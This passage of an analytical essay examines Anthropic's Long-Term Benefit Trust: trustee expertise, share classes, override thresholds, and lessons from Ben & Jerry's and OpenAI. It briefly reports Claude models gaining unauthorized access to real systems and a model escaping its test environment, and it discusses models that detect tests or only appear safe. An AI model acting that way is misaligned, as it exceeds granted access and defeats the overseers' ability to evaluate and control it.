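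The same closed process can let the Trust drift from its purpose. Trustees decide what kinds of knowledge their successors need, and if they have lost their only specialist in a subject, they may not notice what they no longer understand. This can happen fast because the Trust is so small. When it chose Stubbs, the voters were presumably Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke, so two votes would have been enough.

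The hospital comparison offers limited reassurance because outsiders can more easily notice a badly run hospital. Patients and doctors complain, inspectors visit, and in the United States a state attorney general can take the board of a charitable hospital to court. If Anthropic's trustees neglected their work, outsiders might see no sign of it until something went badly wrong with one of the company's models.

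An outside body could nominate candidates for one seat, or the Trust's rules could reserve a seat for a particular field. Either change would leave the trustees in charge of most appointments while making it harder for the Trust to lose its expertise in a field.

### The missing specialist

"AI safety" covers several kinds of work. Some of it aims to prevent misuse, such as criminals using a model to break into computers. Alignment researchers study how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intended, and how to tell if it is pursuing others. A model that escaped human control because it was pursuing other goals could do enormous harm even if nobody misused it.

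Christiano worked on alignment. Before he founded his research center, he helped develop the technique of training AI models on people's judgments of the models' answers, which became standard in the industry. Matheny also knew a good deal about AI risk, although his field was closer to national security and technology policy.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, said in 2024 that it was "maybe quite concerning" if both men had left and the trustees were not replacing them with other safety experts. He had the same worry about the board of directors. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI risk research, left the board when Kreps joined it. The trustees still had two empty seats to fill when Stein-Perlman wrote. They have since appointed four people, none of them alignment researchers.

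The original Trust had one alignment researcher, or two safety experts if Matheny counts, and both left for reasons unrelated to the people who came later. The larger change was in the other seats. Robinson went on to run the Centre for Effective Altruism, a leading organization in a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and Shah had worked at GiveWell, a charity evaluator closely tied to the same movement. Many people in the movement were worrying about an AI catastrophe years before most officials had heard of the idea. The four newer trustees made their careers in American public institutions and universities.

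Anthropic presents the breadth as deliberate. When it introduced Cuéllar, it said the Trust's membership reflected that AI would affect global health, international security and society as a whole, not only technology or business. That is a good argument for having an economist among five trustees, but it doesn't explain why none of the five should be an alignment researcher, particularly when one seat is empty.

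After reading Anthropic's registration statement, Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". But in the statement's opening pages, Anthropic listed AI safety first among the trustees' four intended fields of expertise. It had listed the same fields in the same order when it presented the Trust in 2023, when Christiano was a member. By October 2026, Fontaine covered national security, Bernanke public policy and Shah social enterprise, but nobody obviously covered AI safety.

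The registration statement is not exactly false, because Anthropic wrote that the Trust is "intended" to have trustees with these kinds of expertise. But an investor who read the sentence quickly would probably assume that at least one trustee was a safety expert. Mowshowitz's description of the membership was more accurate, and so was Anthropic's own July announcement of Bernanke's appointment. The announcement summed up the trustees' experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics, with no mention of AI safety.

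One could defend Anthropic's list by defining expertise more loosely. Shah has spent three years on the Trust, and the first version of Anthropic's safety policy required a company official to report to the trustees every quarter and point out any failures to follow the policy. Someone who reads such reports carefully for three years learns a lot. Fontaine knows how governments think about dangerous technology. Bernanke has at least shown that he takes the most extreme risk seriously by endorsing a book about it, but taking a risk seriously doesn't require knowing how to test for it.

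If Anthropic told the trustees that a new model had passed all its safety tests, an alignment researcher would ask whether the model could tell it was being tested, because a model that could might pass all of them and still be unsafe. The researcher would also ask whether training had made the model behave well or had only taught it to look good in tests. A trustee without that background might not think of either question.

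Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. It is a technical question whether such an incident is an ordinary security lapse or an early sign of something worse. Five days later Cuéllar was no longer a trustee, which left a global health executive, a foreign policy specialist and an economist to judge that question for the Trust.

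### Can the trustees manage without one?

Trustees have a right to request resources, which they could presumably use to have Anthropic's researchers explain a test result or to have the company pay for an outside expert. After the July incidents, Anthropic itself planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. For a well-defined question, getting this kind of help probably works nearly as well as having a specialist on the Trust.

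Relying on advisers works less well when the trustees don't know there is a question to ask, or when two experts disagree and the trustees must decide which to believe. Anthropic's own researchers may be honest, but they depend on the company for their salaries and often own its shares. The Trust would get more independent advice if it employed a technical specialist whom Anthropic could not dismiss. The company mentioned no such person when it announced Fontaine, Cuéllar or Bernanke. A full-time adviser would be especially useful because the trustees have other work. Shah and Fontaine each run an organization, and Stubbs is still a professor.

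Another defense is that the trustees mostly choose directors and do not have to evaluate models themselves. Bernanke and Shah have both run large organizations, and they are probably better than most alignment researchers at judging whether a candidate would stand up to a forceful chief executive. This is an advantage because even an expert director is of little use if they always give way.

But somebody has to know enough about AI safety to recognize a director who is good at it. The four directors whom the Trust appears to have elected came from software, entertainment, government and medicine. Dario Amodei, the chief executive they are supposed to check, was an AI safety researcher before he co-founded Anthropic and knows far more about the subject than any of them. If neither the Trust nor its directors include an independent specialist, both depend on him and his staff to understand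 the risks. The trustees also have to decide when to remove a director, and they can hardly remove one over a reckless release unless they can tell that it was reckless.

Stubbs's background addresses part of the criticism. Cosmologists like him spend years working out whether a faint signal is real or comes from a fault in the instrument, and similar problems arise when researchers test an AI model. He should be able to read a technical report and find the weak points in its statistics. Daniela Amodei praised him for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". His work for JASON has also given him practice advising on dangerous technologies outside his specialty.

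Stubbs lacks long experience of the particular ways in which AI models go wrong. He could learn much of this, as many physicists who moved into AI have done, including Dario Amodei. But it would take time, and his work on AI at Harvard was mostly about how researchers and teachers should use it. He can check a safety argument presented to the Trust, but the Trust still has nobody whose own research would suggest which arguments are missing.

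The trustees could fix this by giving the fifth seat to an alignment researcher, but suitable candidates are scarce. Many of the strongest candidates work for Anthropic or its competitors and own shares in them. Others work for governments or testing organizations that deal with Anthropic, and might have to step down, as Matheny and Christiano did. The field is also small, so independent candidates are hard to find. Christiano, for example, had worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI and written papers with him. A trustee with such ties would understand the technical questions better than Bernanke, but might find it harder to vote against an old colleague. The Trust therefore has reason to include both kinds of people, and its five seats leave room to do so.

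## Can shareholders, founders or employees overrule the Trust?

Anthropic acknowledged from the start that shareholders could overrule the trustees. It wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that "failsafe" provisions would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Its outside lawyers presented this as a protection for shareholders against the trustees. Neither the company nor the lawyers said how large the supermajority had to be, and Anthropic kept the Trust Agreement private until October 2026.

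### The case for "maybe powerless"

Stein-Perlman based his 2024 essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, on the fact that Anthropic had not published how large a supermajority of shareholder votes was needed to strip the trustees of their powers. If it was two thirds, and a few investors such as Amazon and Google held most of the votes, they could agree among themselves to do it. If it was 95%, almost any sizable fund could block them by refusing.

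He added that shareholders might never need to use the power. Trustees who expected to lose their authority if they angered investors might avoid angering them. The absence of any public fight over the Trust is therefore hard to interpret, since it could mean that everyone agreed or that the trustees avoided decisions that investors would oppose.

Stein-Perlman also treated the secrecy as evidence. He could think of no way that publishing the percentages would hurt Anthropic unless they made the Trust look weak, so he suspected that they did. This part of the argument is less convincing, because private companies rarely publish their agreements with investors, and lawyers tend to advise clients against disclosing more than they have to. But Anthropic was also citing the Trust as a reason to believe it would put safety before profit, so it should have expected people to ask for the terms.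 Stein-Perlman had suggested an easy compromise, in which an outsider would read the agreement and publish an opinion of it.

Some readers replied that a power others can limit is still a power. That seems right as far as it goes. A supermajority of investors takes time to assemble, and in the meantime new directors could hold back a model. Other readers thought that Anthropic had to prove its case, because few corporate oversight bodies turn out to be effective in a crisis. One proposed counting investors' votes by the square root of their holdings, so that an owner of 16% would have four times the say of an owner of 1%, instead of sixteen times. (An investor could get around this by splitting its shares among several companies.)

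Stein-Perlman accepted that another group might need to step in if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate. He objected mainly that the public could not tell who that group was or what it would need to do so.

He at first suspected a second loophole in the clause that lets the company and some long-standing shareholders enforce the Trust. He later said he had heard that this was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. That is probably correct, since a trust without beneficiaries needs someone else who can go to court. Enforcing the Trust requires persuading a court that the trustees have breached their duty, whereas overriding it takes only votes, even if the trustees have behaved well.

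### The thresholds in the certificate

The certificate of incorporation, unlike the Trust Agreement, was a public record that anyone could order from Delaware. One reader paid $60 for the March 2025 version. Stein-Perlman, who had obtained a copy in June 2024, reported in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* that the voting thresholds were the only new information that was even moderately important. He was slightly reassured to have found nothing worse, but his concerns remained.

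The thresholds depended on how long the Trust had held its full right to elect directors. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries against documents, describes two alternative sets of approvals for each period.

| Period | Approval by separate groups | Or approval by all voters together |
|---|---|---|
| Until one year after the phase-in ended | Majorities of the founders' shares, the Series A investors' shares and the other preferred shares | 75% of voting power |
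| From then on | 75% of the founders' voting common shares, plus other approvals | 85% of voting power |

Series A was Anthropic's first large investment round. The entries for the earlier and later periods are inconsistent about whether the stricter rules began in November 2024 or a year later. Both dates are well before Bernanke joined, so the stricter rules applied when he did unless Anthropic had changed them in the meantime. Raising the threshold from 75% to 85% reduced the votes needed to block a change from just over 25% to just over 15%.

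loops, who studied the version of the certificate in force in October 2026, found nothing in it that would let other shareholders override the Trust. The certificate allowed the Class T share to be turned into ordinary stock, but this required both a supermajority of several classes of shareholders and the consent of the Trust. On that reading, the trustees could block the conversion. The supermajority requirement would then mostly prevent the trustees from giving up their own powers too easily, for example under pressure from a friendly chief executive.

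Under Delaware law, a company's board normally has to approve a change to the certificate of incorporation before shareholders vote on it, and a class of stock that would lose its special rights gets a separate vote. The Trust owns all of the Class T stock, so it would be the only voter in its class.

loops therefore concluded that any rule for dismantling the Trust against its will had to be in the Trust Agreement. Stein-Perlman had bought the certificate to find out how strong the failsafe was, and it probably could not have told him.

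### Five letters of stock

Anthropic's October registration statement showed who would have votes once the company was public. Its common stock now comes in five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees, except the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
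| F | The co-founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | The election and removal of its own directors | No |

Amazon and Google are much less of a worry because their Class N shares gain votes only if they sell them to an unaffiliated buyer. Rijo found in the exhibits that Amazon's stake is also capped at 12%. But a large supplier can put pressure on a company without voting. Rijo reported that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so if the Trust's directors delayed a profitable model, it could cost Anthropic some of Google's funding as well as revenue from customers.

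Public shareholders have very little say. The registration statement warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, as Lichtenberg noted. Even if they all voted the same way, they would have 49.9% against the founders' 50.1%. The founders use the Class F share to elect every director the Trust does not, so the founders and trustees choose the whole board.

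The founders hold this majority of the vote while owning only about 10% of the company. Each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in total. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company between them and the same 50.1% of the vote. Selling more shares to the public would not dilute their voting percentage either.

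The founders have to use the Class F share together. If most of them can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders favored a proposal by 70 to 30 while the founders were deadlocked, the Class F votes would also divide 70 to 30, and the proposal would pass. Dario Amodei would have some extra influence even then, because two charities have irrevocably given him the right to vote their shares.

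The Class F share lapses once Founder LLC has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so five would have to leave first. If only three remained, any two of them would decide how to cast 50.1% of the vote.

After the share lapses, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. An investor who bought most of the voting shares would then need several annual elections to replace all the directors that ordinary shareholders can choose, and could not replace those chosen by the Trust. The Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after the lapse. But the founders are probably decades from retirement, so Bernanke's successors are more likely to have that power than he is.

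### What Mowshowitz found

Mowshowitz read the registration statement to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. That implies the founders cannot do it alone, although they control every general shareholder vote. It also suggests a purpose for the Class E stock, which Anthropic describes only as carrying a vote on "certain limited matters" and Popular AI describes as carrying a vote on specified protections. The simplest way to reconcile these accounts is that the Trust's powers are one of those protections, and that the founders need the employees' votes to change them.

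How much this protects the Trust depends on how many employees have to agree. A popular chief executive could probably win a bare majority while the trustees were temporarily unpopular. But under a rule like the old 85% threshold, a committed minority of safety researchers and engineers could block changes to the Trust. Neither Mowshowitz's list of main findings nor the opening pages of the registration statement gives the required percentage.

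The percentage should be in the Trust Agreement, which Rijo lists with the founders' agreement as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 of the October filing. Anthropic blacked out large parts of other exhibits, but Rijo describes them as commercial terms, such as the price of chips and the revenue targets behind Google's funding. So when Anthropic wanted to sell shares, Stein-Perlman got the document he had asked for more than two years earlier.

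The published Trust Agreement does not show whether he was right in 2024. Anthropic rewrote its certificate in September 2026 to prepare for the sale, and it may have revised the agreement too. The version it filed in October is good evidence of who can overrule Bernanke, but much weaker evidence of who could have overruled Christiano.

The October terms were not final either. The registration statement left blanks for the price and number of shares, which Anthropic had to fill in before it could sell any. The company began presenting the offering to investors on 10 November, according to its *Announcements*, and its shares started trading nine days later, according to Euronews's *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Zinner, who used the final prospectus, found that one of the Trust's four board seats needs an additional approval. Mowshowitz wrote on 28 October,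 so his account of the override applies to the preliminary terms. Companies don't usually rewrite their whole system of control two weeks before a sale, but they sometimes adjust it when large investors complain.

Anthropic has also planned for the Class T stock disappearing or ending up with somebody who does not share the company's mission. KSL quotes the company as saying it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If either happened, directors would still have to follow the rules about Anthropic's public purpose, but the company would be back in the position it was in before it created the Trust.

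### A director the founders don't want

Suppose the trustees, with Bernanke's vote, give Kreps's empty seat to an outspoken researcher who thinks Anthropic should release models more slowly, and the founders strongly object. The table compares the founders' options in July 2026, when Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, with their options after the share sale.

| | July 2026 | After the share sale |
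|---|---|---|
| Who can elect or remove this director? | The trustees | The trustees, unless this is the seat that needs another approval |
| Who elects the other three directors? | Common shareholders elect two and preferred shareholders one | The founders |
| Who can change the Trust without its consent? | A supermajority of shareholders | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

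In July, the founders could not have voted against the researcher, because common shares carried no vote on the Trust's seats. They could not have removed the researcher afterward either. If loops is right, they also could not have converted the Class T share without the trustees' agreement. Their last resort would have been the failsafe in the Trust Agreement.

Anthropic had not published the failsafe's percentages. If they matched the stricter ones in the certificate, the founders would have had two options. The first was to reach 85% of the voting power, which would have required the support of nearly every large investor, and holders of a little over 15% could have stopped them. The second was to get approval from separate groups, starting with 75% of the founders' own voting shares. The seven founders have roughly equal holdings, so five would have had only 71%. Six would have had to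 agree, so any two founders could have saved the researcher's seat. Even with six founders in favor, the other groups would still have had to approve.

In the same dispute after the share sale, the founders could not use their 50.1% against the researcher, because it does not apply to the Trust's seats. They could replace any of the other three directors, but those three could not outvote the Trust's four if all its seats were filled. Adding seats would not help, because the Trust is entitled to a majority of the board whatever its size. A pension fund that disliked the researcher could sell its shares or complain.

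If the trustees had chosen the researcher for the seat that needs an additional approval, whoever gives that approval could refuse it. Otherwise the founders would have to campaign inside the company for employees' help in changing the Trust. Four of the seven founders could commit the Class F share, where six might have been needed before. If enough employees declined to help, the trustees would keep the researcher on the board.

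In July the founders needed the support of investors, but because of the share sale they now need the support of their own staff instead. Staff are easier than investors for a chief executive to reach, and easier to organize. In 2023, within days of Sam Altman's dismissal by OpenAI's directors, more than nine in ten employees signed a letter threatening to quit.

### Should anyone be able to overrule the trustees?

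An override lets other people correct a harmful decision by the Trust while there is still time. Without one, four or five trustees would control most of Anthropic's board for as long as they liked and choose their own successors. Neither voters nor customers can remove them. Three trustees might fall under the influence of a foreign government, a competitor or one persuasive colleague, and elect directors who did harm. A court could step in only if somebody proved a breach of duty, which would be hard.

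An override also made sense in 2023 because the Trust was an experiment, and Anthropic needed a way to change it if the design was wrong.

But the override also works when the trustees are right. The Trust is most useful if it stops a release that would make a great deal of money but might be dangerous. The founders and employees would then vote on whether the trustees had gone too far, though the founders would presumably have approved the release and many employees would own shares that were about to fall in price.

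As Fed chair, Bernanke led a body that others could overrule. Congress can change the Federal Reserve's powers with an ordinary law, and did so after the 2008 rescues, yet few people would call the Fed powerless. A body can make unpopular decisions for years if overruling it is slow, public and politically risky. That is the best reply to Stein-Perlman's title, but the comparison is limited because Congress answers to voters who live with the consequences of the Fed's decisions. Letting Anthropic's founders and staff overrule the Trust is closer to letting bankers vote on their regulator's powers, since the Trust is meant to oversee their company.

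In some ways, employees are still a better choice than investors to overrule the Trust. They know the technology, and some would have run the safety tests at issue, while an outside shareholder would have only press reports to go on. Staff would be among the first to notice if the trustees had misunderstood something. If the trustees were right, researchers could say so to their colleagues, which might persuade them more than anything Bernanke could say.

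But employees depend on the company for their pay, and its executives decide whom to hire. The Class E stock also disappears if its holder joins a rival, Rijo reported. This keeps competitors from collecting votes in Anthropic, but a researcher who leaves in protest also loses the vote by joining another AI company, as many such researchers do. Whether employees vote in secret would also matter a lot, because few people want their manager to know that they sided against the chief executive.

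Anthropic could keep the override and make it harder to abuse. A waiting period of a few months would prevent the founders from using it hastily in a dispute over one model, but would still let them remove a Trust that had gone badly wrong. The trustees could also have the right to publish their case before employees voted. Anthropic's status as a listed company already helps a little, because it must generally report a change of control or an amendment to its certificate within four business days. Stein-Perlman had asked the company to promise to announce such changes, and the law now requires it to announce the largest ones.

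The trustees have a time advantage because directors can postpone a release in an afternoon, while the founders would need to organize a vote to undo the Trust's choice of directors. A delay of a few weeks could allow time to repeat a safety test or warn the government. To win a longer fight, the trustees would need the trust of several thousand employees who see Dario Amodei at company meetings and may never have met Bernanke, so he and the other trustees would be wise to introduce themselves before they need those employees' votes.

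## Would the trustees use their power against the company?

Bernanke and his fellow trustees can replace directors, but they may not choose to, and they may not get what they want if they do. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) looked for other companies that took investors' money and then let people the investors had not chosen sacrifice profit for a mission. They found two, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. At both companies, the mission's defenders started a public fight and lost.

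Trusts or foundations control several other well-known companies, but they usually want the business to make money. For example, the foundation that controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk needs the company's dividends to pay for medical research.

### Ben & Jerry's against its owner

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board on which nine of the eleven directors were independent and chose their own successors. They were mainly responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

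For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private. In July 2021 the independent directors decided to end sales in the territory that Israel has occupied since 1967, and Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The chief executive also promised to stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors told NBC they had not agreed to that. The promise was also hard to keep because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers based on location.

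At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a short period, though it had also just published disappointing results. *Harvard Law* (Gioino 2026), a *Fortune* article, gives a loss of $20–26 billion over the following months, but other causes had more time to affect that figure. Fried and Reiter list the chief executive's 2022 retirement announcement among the consequences, although the Reuters headline they cite mentions a "GSK debacle" and an activist investor and does not mention ice cream.

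In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee ownership of the Israeli business, so he could keep selling there indefinitely. The directors sued, settled and sued again. The settlement won them some concessions, including Unilever's promise, as amended, to spend $2 million a year on Palestinian almonds or their growers for at least ten years.

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in late 2025. The new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees on the board. The former directors have asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

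Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors harmed investors and also achieved the opposite of what they saw as their mission. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.) *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, instead blames the parent company, arguing that nothing checks a parent's power over a subsidiary with a social purpose. The facts fit both accounts, because the directors chose to fight Unilever even though its control of the business meant they could not win.

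### The dismissal at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors had far more legal power. They governed a nonprofit that fully controlled the business, and investors had been warned to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a director. They left the chair, Greg Brockman, out of the meeting, and he resigned in protest.

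Microsoft, which owned 49% of the business, had a few minutes' warning before OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty. One of them answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues, and 700 of the 770 employees threatened to follow unless the board resigned. They included Mira Murati, whom the directors had first named to replace Altman, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed him. Altman got his job back, and three of those four directors left the board. Sutskever and Murati, who both reportedly cared a great deal about safety, later founded competing companies.

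Fried and Reiter count this as double trouble too, since the directors put investors at risk and may have made OpenAI less safe. But according to Stokel-Walker, an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. The result was worse than if the board had done nothing, since Altman ended up in charge either way and the directors lost their seats, but it is hard to know how many of the researchers would have left anyway.

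Neither board had arranged the support it needed before it acted. Ben & Jerry's directors announced a policy that only Unilever could carry out. OpenAI's directors dismissed a popular chief executive and gave the public little explanation beyond saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Anthropic's trustees could act less dramatically by electing one new director and leaving the chief executive in place. If they ever wanted to replace him, they would need directors who agreed, a successor who would stay, and an explanation ready for employees the same day.

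### Fried's case for the override

Critics usually say that people in a trustee's position will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its founders and employees want profit. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much. "Benefit to humanity" is harder to measure than profit, so a company can't reward trustees for producing it, and investors can't vote them out for misjudging it.

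Fried therefore likes the failsafe in Anthropic's Trust Agreement, which he and Reiter call a "kill switch". When they published the paper in May 2026, the kill switch allowed a supermajority of shareholders to end the arrangement. Fried told Gioino that he expected the trustees to push the company in a certain direction but back off if investors strongly objected, since the trustees would not want to lose their positions. But he thought waiting for the trustees or their directors to agree could "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

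A safety critic could accept Fried's prediction and dislike the design because of it. If trustees back off whenever investors object strongly, they will back off in disputes over the most profitable models, including any that are also the most dangerous. Fried and Reiter reply that investors would be unlikely to remove the trustees "when humanity is actually at risk", and that they might fear public anger or government action if they did.

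This reply works best when everyone can see the danger. Suppose the trustees want to delay models that each have a one-in-fifty chance of causing a disaster. The delays could be well worth their cost, but 49 times out of 50 a competitor could release a similar model and nothing terrible would happen. Investors would see the lost revenue every time, and after a few delays they could sincerely believe the trustees were being unreasonable.

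Fried and Reiter also doubt that one cautious company can achieve much, because its competitors will take the opportunities it gives up and its engineers may leave to join them. This is a serious objection to a long delay, but a weaker one to a delay of a few weeks to fix a specific fault, especially if Anthropic's model is ahead of the others.

Fried's argument has become less reassuring to investors since the share sale. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees, so outside shareholders no longer have the protection that Fried valued. This gives safety critics less reason to fear Wall Street, but it makes it more of a concern that the trustees will give way to the managers they are meant to supervise.

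### What makes a safety commitment last?

Roberto Tallarita, another Harvard law professor, has mostly written about overseers who do too little. He and Lucian Bebchuk argued that directors put shareholders first because shareholders elect them and companies often link directors' pay to the share price. In 2023 he wrote about OpenAI that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI companies need so much investment. In 2024 he pointed out that state attorneys general, who usually enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, are too busy and understaffed to do it well.

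In the *Lawfare* podcast *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* of 10 November, Frazier (2026) and Tallarita discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit. Tallarita's earlier work implies that it will last only if the people in charge have a reason to keep it, or someone outside has both the power and the will to enforce it.

Anthropic meets the first part of that standard halfway. The trustees own no shares, and investors do not elect the directors the trustees choose, which removes two reasons to put profit first. But a trustee who works hard on safety earns no more than one who does not, so the arrangement depends on trustees who care about the mission for its own sake. Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five such people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of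 those individuals".

Outside enforcement looks weaker at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can intervene if OpenAI's foundation neglects its mission, and the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Anthropic's Trust is not a charity, so no state official appears to have similar power over it, and its trustees cannot halt a release. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who left the Trust in 2024, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

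Anthropic also still needs money. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) said the company would probably spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars. Investors may be less patient if directors also delay a product.

### How independent are the trustees?

The ban on owning shares protects the trustees from the most obvious temptation, which is to put their own investment first. Bernanke also has little to fear for his career, since he is already famous and does not need Anthropic's executives to recommend him for another job. A younger trustee would have more to lose by being seen as difficult.

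The one-year terms leave room for quiet pressure on trustees. The trustees could decline to re-elect a colleague who often annoyed them or the company, and outsiders could not tell this from an ordinary departure. Publishing the vote on each re-election would help.

Trustees also have to find out about a problem before they can object to it. OpenAI's directors did not learn of ChatGPT's release until afterward, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fried and Reiter cite. Anthropic's trustees are further from company decisions than directors are, because they do not sit on the board. The charter entitles them to five days' notice of certain major transactions, which is enough time to call a meeting but probably not to find a new director. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to leave decisions about releasing a dangerous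 model to the board. If managers do not bring such a decision to the board, the directors chosen by the trustees may never vote on it.

The trustees may even have used one of their four board seats for Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Fried and Reiter list her among the Trust's directors as of April 2026, but loops counted Chris Liddell instead. The trustees may have had a good reason, such as keeping an experienced leader on the board.

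Some trustees have outside ties that the ban on shares does not cover. Shah runs a health charity and Fontaine runs a think tank, and both need donors. At the sale price of $83 a share, the founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity were worth about $110 billion, and Anthropic's own fund for public benefit was worth about $70 billion. The head of almost any nonprofit would hope for a small part of that money. This conflict of interest is possible but has not been reported, and Anthropic could prevent it by barring grants to organizations that trustees run.

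In 2015, the year after he left the Fed, Bernanke became a paid senior adviser to the hedge fund Citadel and the bond manager PIMCO. It is unclear whether he still advised either firm when he joined the Trust. Either firm could own Anthropic's shares, or the debt of the companies that build its data centers. An adviser who knew Anthropic's confidential plans would have to keep them from such a client, and be careful even about giving general opinions on the AI industry. If he still holds either post, he should disclose it and stay out of any decision that could particularly affect that firm.

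### Silence and inaction

Fried and Reiter wrote in May that Anthropic had not yet had a public meltdown. They said they did not know why, but suggested that the company might be too young, might have the right people, or might have given its trustees too little power to cause one.

Trustees can also get their way without the public knowing. In 2008, according to Ben & Jerry's independent directors, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever agreed to keep the factory open. The directors described the episode in a lawsuit fourteen years later. If Anthropic's trustees had talked its executives out of a release last spring, the public might not learn of it until the two sides fell out.

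Or the trustees may have had little to oppose. The Next Web noted that Anthropic once held back a model after it escaped its test environment. If managers are already cautious, trustees can agree with them and still be doing their job.

A change to Anthropic's safety rules in February 2026 is a better test, though it came before Bernanke joined. Anthropic had promised to pause work on a model it considered dangerous, but it dropped the promise for cases where a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Under at least the 2024 version of the rules, the board was supposed to consult the trustees about changes. The trustees may have supported this one, since a pause by one company achieves less when others carry on. They may also have objected and lost, or seen the new text too late to affect it.

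Critics brought up the same change in November. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organized the "MisAnthropic Statement", which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" the day before its shares began trading. Its signatories included the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). When it announced the statement, the center complained that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. If the trustees thought the new rules were safe enough, they could have answered that complaint more convincingly than the company, because they had no shares to sell.

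The board would normally have had to approve the founders' new share, which carries 50.1% of most votes. If the board still had the six members that loops counted in October, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan could probably have blocked the share by voting against it together. The vote would have been tied, and Dario Amodei, who stood to gain from the share, presumably could not have broken the tie. So at least one of the three probably did not oppose it. They may have had sound reasons, because the founders' control also protects the company from a hostile buyer who cares less about safety.

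It is unclear what the trustees thought of the share, or of that autumn's resignations and calls to slow AI development. They had no duty to comment on everything, and a trustee who publicly criticized the company every month would soon hear less from its staff. But they could say more without revealing secrets. The Federal Reserve names each official who votes against an interest rate decision, as it did throughout Bernanke's time as chair. The trustees could similarly publish how many formal objections they had made in a year and how many the company had accepted, which would be informative even if they had made none.

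Kreps's empty board seat is easier to judge because the vacancy was public. The trustees did not fill it during Bernanke's first three months, whatever they were doing in private.

### What would a resignation cost?

If the trustees could not agree to replace a director, Bernanke could still resign and say why. Shareholders could lose a lot of money. At $83 a share and roughly 17 billion shares, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion, so every 1% fall in the price would cost them $14 billion. The founders, who own about a tenth of the company, would lose about $1.4 billion of that. Nobody can predict how far the price would fall, but a former Fed chair who said that Anthropic had ignored a serious danger would probably get investors' attention. Regulators would ask questions, and some researchers who joined because of the company's reputation for safety might leave.

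If Bernanke resigned over a disagreement, the damage to the company would depend on what he could say. Trustees see confidential information, so he might have to keep his statement vague or risk a legal dispute. If he mentioned only a difference of opinion, the company could describe the disagreement in its own way. US securities rules require a listed company to report when a director resigns over a disagreement, and to publish any letter the director sends about it. Trustees are not directors, so Anthropic might not have to do the same for Bernanke. It could promise to publish trustees' resignation letters, with any dangerous technical details removed.

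A resignation also gives up a vote. When Ben & Jerry's remaining independent directors resigned in protest, only the owner's appointees were left on the board. If Bernanke resigned in protest, the other trustees would choose his successor after consulting Anthropic. Public criticism from former insiders doesn't always change much either. Altman kept his job after two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves.

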